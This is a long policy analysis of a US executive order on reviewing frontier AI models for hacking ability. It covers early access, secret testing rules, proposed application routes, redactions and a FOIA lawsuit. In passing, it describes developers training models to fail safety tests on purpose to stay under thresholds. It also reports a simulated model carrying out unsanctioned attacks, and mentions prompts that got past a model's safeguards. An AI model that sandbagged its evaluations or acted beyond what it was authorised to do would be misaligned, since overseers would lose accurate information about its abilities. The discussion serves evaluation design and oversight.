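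### Early access to someone else's model

The order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners, so organisations that want to become partners have no role in the decision. It also contains no selection criteria, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

OpenAI supplied the names of customers for the June preview of GPT-5.6. Its executives said they couldn't share how the White House approved those customers (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Amazon's Bedrock, a platform through which businesses use AI models, was one route to the preview, according to Quartz. In practice, a company needed OpenAI to submit its name, so a start-up unknown to OpenAI had no obvious way to get access.

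The White House may have taken over more of the selection since then. It launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerability information. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts an anonymous source's claim to CNBC that the programme would let the White House decide which companies get new models. If the claim is right, applicants might do better to approach the government than the developer.

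Some small organisations have a stronger claim to access. Section 2 of the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section doesn't mention companies that sell security software to those hospitals and banks. Such a company could lose business even from a short delay in getting access. During the preview of GPT-5.6, for example, a competitor with access could have searched the software of the company's clients for flaws.

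### Who heard the rules in August

The White House has not published a list of the companies it briefed on the framework on 4 August. 高 puts the total at more than ten.

Reports differ on whether smaller companies were included. Forlini's sources said they were, but Nolan's source said only a handful of companies took part. A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations about the framework.

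These accounts may be compatible. Axios described several meetings that day, so Nolan's source may have attended only one of them. "Smaller" could also mean smaller than Microsoft, which would include companies worth billions of dollars, and "generally" allows exceptions. Officials had already included at least one younger company in May, when Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a briefing on the planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which cites The Information.

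Small developers and open-weight developers are different groups, although critics often mention them together. Nvidia and Meta, which have both released open-weight models, attended the August meetings, so open-weight development had powerful representatives there. Small companies with closed models had less in common with the known attendees.

Officials told companies at the August briefing that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month, according to Semafor. They could have used such an event to tell uninvited developers where to apply without revealing anything about the tests. In mid-October, Conner still listed access to the framework among the open questions.

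### Do private rules favour large companies?

A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump in September that sharing the White House AI framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, published by The Next Web, argues that a company that knows what reviewers want can build for it, while others have to guess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, so they could steer the rules towards things they already did. For example, a requirement to keep models in a high-security environment costs little for a company that has already built one. Semafor adds that companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for review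 because they know too little about it.

The other part is a worry, reported by Nolan, that buyers will prefer closed models they see as "government-approved". A hospital's lawyer might choose a reviewed model over an equally safe exempt one because the choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. On this view, an exemption harms open-weight developers even though it seems to favour them.

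Others reply that companies outside the regime are better off because they will face fewer regulatory obstacles as they try to catch up with the leaders, a view Nolan also mentions. Legislators often set high thresholds for this reason, such as the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53. So far, the only developers known to have delayed a model at the government's request are Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest.

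Both effects could apply to the same company. Suppose the start-up earns $400,000 a month from a new model. If an exemption lets it launch a month earlier, it gains $400,000. If it then loses a $700,000 contract because the bank insists on a reviewed model, the exemption has cost it $300,000 overall. Whether an exemption helps a company depends on how many of its customers care about the review, and nobody has published data on that.

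Researchers could best start with tender documents, counting how many hospitals, banks and agencies ask for a government-reviewed model and comparing the number with the period before August 2026. The worry about customers is probably exaggerated if two tenders in a hundred include this request, but serious if 40 do. Market shares would be harder to interpret, because reviewed models also tend to be the most capable and would probably win many customers anyway. It would be fairer to compare reviewed and exempt models with similar test scores and prices.

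To test the claim about preparation, outsiders would need the government's records of each request, including the company's size, the dates of the request and the answer, and the outcome. If briefed companies waited 10 days for a ruling and others waited 50 for rulings on similar models, that would support the critics. Similar waits would count against them, unless many small companies had never applied because they didn't know how. Researchers would have to survey those companies, since they wouldn't appear in the records.

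None of this evidence seems to exist yet. The Next Web suggests that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the competition complaint. Briefings would end the unequal access to information, but they wouldn't change what a hospital's lawyer prefers.

The case for publishing an application route doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Small developers need a ruling to be sure they are outside the regime if that is an advantage, and a way to ask for a review if being reviewed is an advantage.

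### What a usable route would include

A small developer should be able to request a ruling, a review or early access by sending one public form to one named office. The fee should depend on the developer's size. The office should answer in writing, with reasons, by a fixed date, and the developer should be able to appeal. The office should also publish its rulings without the applicants' names, so that other developers with the same question may not need to ask.

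Governments already do most of this elsewhere. The table compares three existing procedures with what is publicly known about the American AI review.

| Procedure | Who can apply | Time for an answer | Cost to a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export classification | Any company with a product to classify | 14 days | No fee |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Any AI provider that meets published criteria | 3 months | Usually no fee |
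| FedRAMP before 2025 | In most cases, a cloud company with a federal agency as sponsor | Often more than a year | Up to millions of dollars in preparation and assessment |
| American AI review | Developers, by an unpublished route | Unknown | Unknown |

#### The form and the office

The Commerce Department's export classification procedure is the closest existing model for a ruling. A company that doesn't know how export controls apply to its product can file a request online, in which it describes the product, proposes a classification and explains its reasoning. Officials then only have to check that reasoning, which is usually quicker than working out the classification themselves.

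An AI form could work the same way. The start-up would name the model it fine-tuned, estimate the training compute, attach its own results on public hacking tests, and explain why it thinks the model isn't covered. It would also give a planned release date and say whether it will publish the weights.

The named office could forward difficult cases to the NSA and send back the answer instead of running every test itself. There is a precedent in encryption exports, where the NSA receives copies of some companies' filings under public rules administered by the Commerce Department. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who wants AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian office for applications would achieve some of that even if the tests stayed classified.

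The European Commission opened an online service desk in October 2025 where companies can ask how the AI Act applies to them. The Act also requires national authorities to maintain channels for advising small firms. Both are useful to a company with no lawyers, but they provide general guidance, and a start-up deciding whether to launch next week needs a decision about its own model.

#### The deadline

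Under the export regulations, officials should answer a classification request within 14 calendar days and a request for an advisory opinion within 30 days. Advisory opinions deal with less standard questions, such as whether a particular sale would need a licence. The same deadlines would suit AI, with 14 days when the paperwork is enough to decide and 30 when officials need to run tests.

A deadline does little to help applicants if nothing happens when officials miss it. In the summer of 2025, thousands of export licence applications were reportedly stuck at the bureau that handles these requests. The encryption rules handle delays better, because they let a company start exporting many encryption products to most countries 30 days after it files a complete classification request, unless officials have paused the waiting period.

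An AI office could similarly treat a model as not covered if the office missed its deadline to reply. An overworked official might then let a dangerous model through, but allowing one extension, with written reasons, would reduce that risk. The same default would be reckless for early access, because anybody whose application got lost would receive a powerful hacking model. Applicants for early access who get no reply in time should instead have the right to complain to a more senior official.

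The office would need about three full-time staff to handle 300 requests for rulings a year if each took two working days. Tests would take far longer, so the office should try to settle most cases from documents alone.

#### The fee

Export classification is free. The EU's AI Act gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Small firms use the sandboxes for free, apart from exceptional costs. The Act also requires the bodies that certify high-risk systems to charge small firms less. These measures apply to AI systems and don't determine whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk, but the principle is easy to extend to that decision.

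A ruling based on paperwork should be free, since it costs the government little and officials benefit from hearing about unusual models. A full review requires expensive experts and computers, so the government could charge the largest developers the full cost and waive the fee for companies with less than $10 million in revenue.

Meeting a review's requirements may cost a developer more than the fee. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud services for use by American agencies. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Much of that money pays for documents, security changes and outside assessors. An AI review with a low fee could still be unaffordable for small developers if it required a secure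 facility, so the government should let them use its own.

#### Applying without a sponsor

FedRAMP's history is most relevant to early access. Until 2025, most cloud companies needed a federal agency to sponsor them for authorisation. An agency had little reason to spend staff time on a product it wasn't using, and it couldn't readily use the product until it was authorised. Large companies with existing government contracts could usually find a sponsor, but small companies without contacts often couldn't, even if their product was good.

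In March 2025 the programme announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x. Its first pilot let companies with low-risk services apply without a sponsor. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said that summer that it had authorised 114 services so far that fiscal year, more than twice as many as in the whole previous year. It had also cut the wait for its final review from more than a year to about five weeks. Most of the 114 had come through the old route, so the figures show that officials had worked through a backlog, but not yet how much small companies gain from applying without a sponsor.

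Trusted partners had a similar problem in June 2026, with OpenAI as the sponsor. A better route would let a small security company apply directly to the government, which could confirm that the company meets published criteria such as secure computers, vetted staff and a defensive purpose. OpenAI would still choose its customers, but it would no longer be the only route to eligibility. It might also welcome a list of companies that someone else had vetted.

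#### Reasons, appeals and published rulings

A ruling that said only "covered" would not help the start-up much. The start-up needs to know which ability led to the ruling so that it can decide whether to remove that ability, add safeguards or accept a review. Officials could tell it that the model was too good at writing working exploits, while keeping the test questions and the exact score secret.

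A ruling should also specify what it applies to. A "not covered" ruling could remain valid for the version the developer described and lapse if further training made the model substantially better at hacking. Even a valid ruling would offer limited protection, because export advisory opinions don't bind the Commerce Department to grant a licence later, and Executive Order 14409 leaves other legal powers intact. If Anthropic had obtained a favourable ruling on Fable 5, the department could still have issued its June directive.

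Companies harmed by an administrative decision on exports can generally appeal to an Under Secretary of Commerce within 45 days. The AI order offers no comparable appeal. An official outside the NSA could hear appeals about AI models if they had clearance to see the tests. The EU lets developers request a reassessment, but generally only after six months, which is too late for a start-up waiting to launch.

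The Commerce Department also publishes some of its advisory opinions with identifying details removed. A published AI ruling could be as short as this: "A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, fine-tuned to find bugs in payment software, is not covered. It finds known types of flaw but rarely writes working exploits." Dozens of start-ups could compare their models with that description.

Some descriptions would identify the applicant anyway, because few companies work in certain fields. The office could publish those rulings only after the model is released. Developers might also submit many slightly different versions of a model to work out where the threshold lies. A limit on requests per model would slow this down, and officials could refuse to rule on versions the developer had no real plan to release.

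## Which details need secrecy

Every ruling an office publishes reveals a little about the test behind it, so officials have some reason to be careful. In the American review, they have withheld nearly everything, even the framework, which The Next Web described in August as not classified. But some details need less secrecy than others. Publishing a question from a hacking test could ruin the test, but naming the office that runs it would do little harm.

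### The case for secrecy

The most familiar argument for secrecy concerns test questions. A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so if somebody posts the tasks and their solutions online, later models may be trained on them and recall the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a model look more capable than it is.

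A further problem with safety tests is that some developers want a low score. Suppose a government restricts any model that solves more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 55. A developer that knew the tasks could train the model to fail ten that it can solve. The model would then score 45 and avoid the restrictions, even though it would be just as good at all other hacking.

A threshold can reveal secrets too. The NSA protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it announced that the rules cover any model that can take over a particular kind of power station controller, foreign spies would learn which equipment American officials worry about. They might also guess that the NSA can already break into it. A test built from flaws that the NSA had found and the manufacturer hadn't fixed would be even more sensitive.

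Published test results can help attackers choose their tools. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused most hacking requests with openly malicious wording, but it never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks. Publishing that finding warns businesses that use the model, but it also helps criminals choose it. Publishing the exact prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards before the flaw was fixed would have been worse.

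Companies may cooperate more with government testing if officials keep what they learn confidential. American testing agreements are voluntary, and an unreleased model's abilities, weaknesses and launch date are very valuable to competitors. A developer that expected a government report to reveal them could refuse to take part or submit a weaker version of the model.

Officials also want to be able to change the rules quickly. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A threshold that took six months to change through public consultation might be out of date before it took effect.

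Harmless facts can also combine to reveal a sensitive one. American intelligence agencies call this the mosaic problem. If a government announced that a model with a score of 41 was exempt and a model with 44 was covered, anybody could infer that the threshold was between 41 and 44. An official worried about this may refuse to release even details that seem harmless, because nobody can be sure what a foreign government already knows.

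### The case for publication

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group. The organisations accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold "some portions", but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They added that Congress was considering its own AI laws and needed to see the framework to write them.

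The letter doesn't specify which portions could stay secret, and "operational details" might include things that should, such as where testers keep an unreleased model. Londoño (2026) is more precise in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts secrecy for information that could help somebody launch an AI-powered cyberattack, and wants officials to protect it with targeted restrictions. He sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art".

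Londoño's main argument is that governments evaluate models to build trust. A government test gives the public a second opinion on the developer's claims. If outsiders don't know who tested the model, what they looked for or what they found, that opinion is worth little, and people may suspect a company passed because of its political connections.

Secret tests do not build public confidence, but they can make a model safer. The executive order is largely about cyber defence, and a secret test can find a flaw that the developer fixes before release. A hospital that uses the model would be safer even if it never heard about the test. Secrecy does more damage when officials use the results to restrict one company and not another, because the public then has to judge the officials as well as the model.

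Some people who support the NSA's role also want more publication. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter that asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He noted that CAISI's published findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

The secrecy may also fail to stop the people it is aimed at. Dahlkamp and colleagues published details of the framework the morning after the August briefing. Foreign intelligence services can read those details, and they probably have better sources than journalists do. Large developers are best placed to design a model just below the threshold, and they are in regular contact with officials, who can share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", as The Next Web notes. A small developer that just wants to know whether it is covered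 has neither an intelligence service's sources nor a large developer's contact with officials.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had published model evaluations for some time before the order. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists among its publications a joint pre-release test that CAISI's predecessor ran with its British counterpart. Under the new name, the centre published reports on DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, all of them Chinese. The last report before the halt put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Even then, most of the centre's work stayed private. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations.

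On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's order. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts.

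The pause was short for Chinese models. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and six days later it and AISI published a joint study of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. NIST's list also has an entry for GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Every model assessment on the list since the halt is of a Chinese model.

These later reports weaken the security explanation for the halt, because they contain the kind of information the halt might have been meant to protect. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two governments published this four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so officials evidently thought that warning defenders was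 worth the risk of informing attackers.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also gives American models' hacking scores for comparison. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and CTF Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
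| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |

A report on an unreleased model could be more sensitive than one on these American models, which the world already knew about. That would be a sensible reason to hold the report until the model comes out. It wouldn't explain why CAISI has published no assessment devoted to an American model since June, although several have gone on sale in that time.

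Security also doesn't explain the gap in published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, since knowing that a chatbot repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan wouldn't help a hacker. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing these findings, and asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to research this and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards, but not censorship.

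### What Britain and the companies publish

AISI has continued to publish results for American models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* came out in April 2026, when Anthropic was restricting the model to selected organisations. AISI then published a comparison on expert-level hacking tasks, in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

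AISI also publishes unflattering results. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did (AISI). *Incident Report* discloses an incident in AISI's own hacking tests.

When two governments publish their test results, outsiders can compare them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* broadly agrees. It finds the same for short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Nobody outside the American government can make such a comparison for its classified tests.

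This record is also evidence about whether publication deters companies from sharing models. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which are unavailable to ordinary customers, and it published the scores. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been willing to share models until at least September, when the White House asked them to hold models back. Publishing scores therefore seems compatible with unusually deep access. But AISI may have agreed to leave out some details, and a company might be less willing to accept a report that threatened a launch.

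AI companies also publish some of their own thresholds. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level for hacking if it could automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it could use previously unknown flaws to develop working attacks on many well-defended critical systems.

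OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, so readers can argue about whether a model meets them without seeing the test questions. The NSA has more to hide than OpenAI, but a description this general names no particular equipment and would reveal very little about what the NSA can do.

### How much value public tests lose

The GLM-5.2 assessment includes a recent example of the contamination problem. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

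The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also depended heavily on the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GPT-5.5 led by about 6 points (81.0% to 75.3%). On PortBench, it led by about 36 points (78.0% to 41.7%).

Contamination may explain only part of this. The two benchmarks test different skills, and scores on an easier test tend to bunch together near the top. Opus 4.8 also scored 26 points lower on PortBench than on the public test. Comparing old questions with new ones of the same kind is a cleaner test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new problems to match a well-known public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

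A public test can therefore mislead people about some developers' models while staying fairly accurate for others. This is a good reason for a regime that has to treat developers evenly to keep test questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding anything else. CAISI published PortBench's purpose, scoring method and results without the tasks, and nobody can train a model to pass the test from that description.

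Testers can also combine public and private tests. Outsiders can repeat the public test, and the private one can expose a model that has memorised the answers. ExploitBench suits the public part because its 41 flaws already have fixes, so the tasks give attackers few new targets.

Testers could publish old questions once they have replaced them. But they need to keep some questions the same to compare models over time. AISI used 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks in its study of open-weight models so that it could compare the results with older ones. If it published and replaced every task each year, it could no longer make that comparison.

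### The details one by one

The table applies these arguments to eight details of a safety regime. "Cleared reviewers" are people outside the office that runs the tests, such as congressional staff or government auditors, who are allowed to read classified papers.

| Detail | Harm from disclosure | Harm from secrecy | Least restrictive option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered model | Developers may design around it | Developers can't tell whether they need a ruling | Publish now |
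| Quantity measured | Shows in general terms what officials fear | Officials can pick a test that catches a company they dislike | Publish now, without naming particular targets |
| Threshold value | May hint at the NSA's abilities, and developers can stay just below it | Officials can move it for one company unnoticed | Publish a summary in words, and show the number to cleared reviewers |
| Test items | Developers can train on them, and some may contain unfixed flaws | Nobody outside can find faulty questions | Show to cleared reviewers, and publish retired items late |
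| Scores | Help attackers choose a model and reveal an unreleased product | Outsiders can't check whether officials treated similar models alike | Publish late, when the model is released |
| Reasons | May describe a flaw that attackers can still use | The developer can't contest the decision and rivals can't learn from it | Publish a summary now and the rest once the flaw is fixed |
| Names of models | Reveal unannounced products | Outsiders can't compare the list with the criteria | Publish late, when outsiders first get access |
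| Names of trusted partners | Show thieves who has access to powerful models | Officials can favour their friends unnoticed | Publish numbers and types now, and most names late |

The choice of test can determine which company a rule covers. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 leads by 4.9 points on CTF Archive, a gap small enough to be chance. A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would cover only Anthropic's model, while a threshold of 68% on CTF Archive would cover only OpenAI's. If officials may choose the test in secret after seeing the scores, they can decide which company to restrict and then pick a test that does so.

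Officials also need to publish how they run the test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint study published six days later. A difference of that size could change the outcome for a model near the threshold.

The threshold value is the hardest item in the table to classify as public or secret. An exact score on a secret test reveals little by itself, since a reader who learns that the threshold is 60 doesn't know what a score of 60 means. A foreign government could use it only alongside information about the questions, but without that information it is also of little use to an outsider checking whether the rulebook is fair.

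Naming a reference model would help more. Officials could announce that they review any model that does better than Opus 4.8 on their private hacking tests. A start-up could then compare its model with Opus 4.8 on public tests and get a fair idea of whether it needed a ruling. The announcement would reveal nothing about the NSA's skills. It would also make the mosaic problem much less serious, because officials would risk less by publishing names and scores once everybody knew roughly where the threshold was.

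Some developers would aim just below Opus 4.8. Officials could keep the exact threshold secret so that nobody could aim too precisely, and deposit a sealed record of it so that outsiders could later check that it hadn't moved. They could also change the threshold immediately in an emergency, as long as they published the change and the reason within, say, 30 days.

The reasons for an official action quickly become less sensitive. When officials acted against Anthropic in June, publishing the prompts would have helped attackers. By 1 July, Anthropic had largely blocked the technique and had itself described the episode, so a public explanation from the Commerce Department would have carried much less risk.

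The trusted partners that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were about 100 operators of critical infrastructure, federal agencies and cyber defence firms, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A large security firm would probably be happy to be named, but a small water company might not be, because a thief could then try to steal an employee's login. Officials could publish the security firm's name straight away and list the water company only as a utility until its security has been checked.

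Cleared reviewers are a weaker safeguard than publication. They can catch an official who moves the threshold for a friend, but they can't tell a start-up where the threshold is or let a rival check their work. They are much better suited to checking test questions, which would do real damage if published, than to checking definitions.

### Redactions with reasons

The same document often contains both secret and harmless details. Officials usually redact it, removing the sensitive passages and publishing the rest. Redaction can easily become an excuse to remove anything embarrassing, so the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require a reason for each redaction. The text from the US House of Representatives applies this rule to three kinds of document.

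- **Developers' own publications.** A developer may redact its safety framework or a report on a new model to protect trade secrets, its safety mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal. It must also keep the removed material for at least five years and send the government a complete copy.
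- **Outside assessments.** The largest developers would have to publish reports by licensed verification organisations. They could redact these only as far as "reasonably necessary", and would again have to describe and justify what they removed.
- **Emergency orders.** The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, and describe and justify any redactions in them.

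A note in place of a missing passage might read, "Two paragraphs on how the model got past a bank's login system, withheld for cybersecurity until the bank has fixed the flaw." Readers still wouldn't know how the attack worked, but they could see that the missing passage is about a bank and not a political argument. They could also ask a year later whether the bank had fixed the flaw.

The bill also lets some officials challenge redactions in the outside assessments. If the Under Secretary for AI Security, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The review can include reading the full report in private. A developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But journalists, rivals and researchers can't start a review, and the bill exempts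 the assessment reports that officials hold from Freedom of Information Act requests.

The bill is less strict with the government. The Secretary has to justify redactions in an emergency order, but the bill doesn't provide for an independent review of them. It also requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, not of the provisional order that must precede a final one and can generally last up to 45 days. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under the bill officials could impose similar ones by provisional order and let them lapse without publishing a reason, although the developer and several congressional committees would get one. Extending the publication rule to provisional orders, perhaps with a 30-day delay, would fix this.

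Under the bill, a developer that releases a model only to customers who must keep it secret for security reasons may delay publishing its report until the first release without those conditions. It must still send the report to the government by the time of the confidential release. A similar rule would suit the government's own scores, which could stay private during a preview and be published on launch day.

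### Public versions of secret court opinions

The United States already has a procedure for publishing secret interpretations of law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, approves requests to spy on people inside the country. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls under a law that allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The law was public, but very few people knew that the court interpreted "relevant" to include records about people not suspected of anything. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents.

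Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The Director of National Intelligence must review each of the court's opinions that contains a significant interpretation of law, and make it public as far as practicable. The Director may release a redacted version or, if even that would endanger national security or intelligence methods, withhold the opinion and publish an unclassified summary by the Attorney General instead. The summary must explain the interpretation and its context as far as security allows, and make clear that the court didn't write it.

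The term "covered frontier model" raises the same problem as "relevant" did. Anyone can read it in Trump's order, but only insiders know how officials interpret it. Under a similar rule, officials would have to publish each significant interpretation of the term. For example, they could announce that "covered" includes models that can find flaws but not exploit them, while keeping the tests behind that decision secret.

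The surveillance procedure has worked reasonably well, though slowly. In October 2018 the court found serious faults in the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans, and the government released a redacted opinion a year later. In 2024 Congress required officials to finish each review within 180 days of starting it. That is still slow for AI, because a developer may have replaced its model by then. A 30-day limit would be more useful and should be manageable for a decision of a few pages.

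The procedure also lets the government decide which opinions are significant and what to remove from them. In an AI regime, an official with that discretion could publish a summary that hides how unusual a decision was. Having a reviewer with a security clearance from outside the testing agencies compare each summary with the original could reduce this risk.

A more basic obstacle in the American AI review is that there may be no written reasoning to declassify. Judges write opinions, but Trump's order doesn't require officials to write down why they decided that a model was covered.

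## Legal routes to unpublished rules

Officials wrote down the framework, though they may never have recorded why a particular model was covered. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies.

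### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Treasury, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies that had joined or been considered for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

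Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request. Protect Democracy asked for faster treatment, and agencies have 10 calendar days to decide whether to grant it. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked Protect Democracy to send the request another way, and the other two agencies missed the 10-day deadline.

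On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the government of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime" but expressly leaves out classified information, including the hacking benchmarks and the coverage threshold. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, a start-up would therefore not learn what score makes its model covered, though it could learn the definitions, the procedure and the names of the trusted partners.

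Protect Democracy, the non-profit, sued three days before the ordinary deadline expired for most of the agencies, so its best argument at that point was about speed. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and release the records by 30 September. It argued that the records would soon be out of date because new models were going through the review every few weeks.

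In mid-September the science office released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

According to Bot Mutiny, the two sides told the court on 15 September that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, documents identifying the trusted partners, and any records used to tell AI companies the terms of Gold Eagle. It dropped its request for a list of the developers that had joined the framework. The Information reports that the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld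 all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

That refusal came 84 days after the request, which is quick for a FOIA request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request in the 2025 financial year. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests that year, and many reporters have stopped using the law for work with a shorter deadline than a book. A small developer with a launch next month could hardly rely on FOIA to get unpublished rules in time.

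### What the index of withheld records reveals

An agency that withholds records in a FOIA lawsuit usually has to describe each one and justify keeping it secret. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. This table summarises the government's index as Bot Mutiny describes it.

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
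| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The 28 messages, all emails except for one letter from the Commerce Department, are the most revealing entries. Bot Mutiny's summary describes them as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access". The government's justification is that the names come from confidential customer lists ONCD received. So companies submitted names, and officials told them which partners had clearance. This supports Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 preview, in which the government approved customers one by one, more than the accounts in which officials merely knew who the customers were.

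The evidence isn't conclusive, because the summary doesn't identify the labs. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI opened its preview, but Mythos 5 also went back to selected organisations the day the preview opened. Either way, officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing it seven weeks afterwards.

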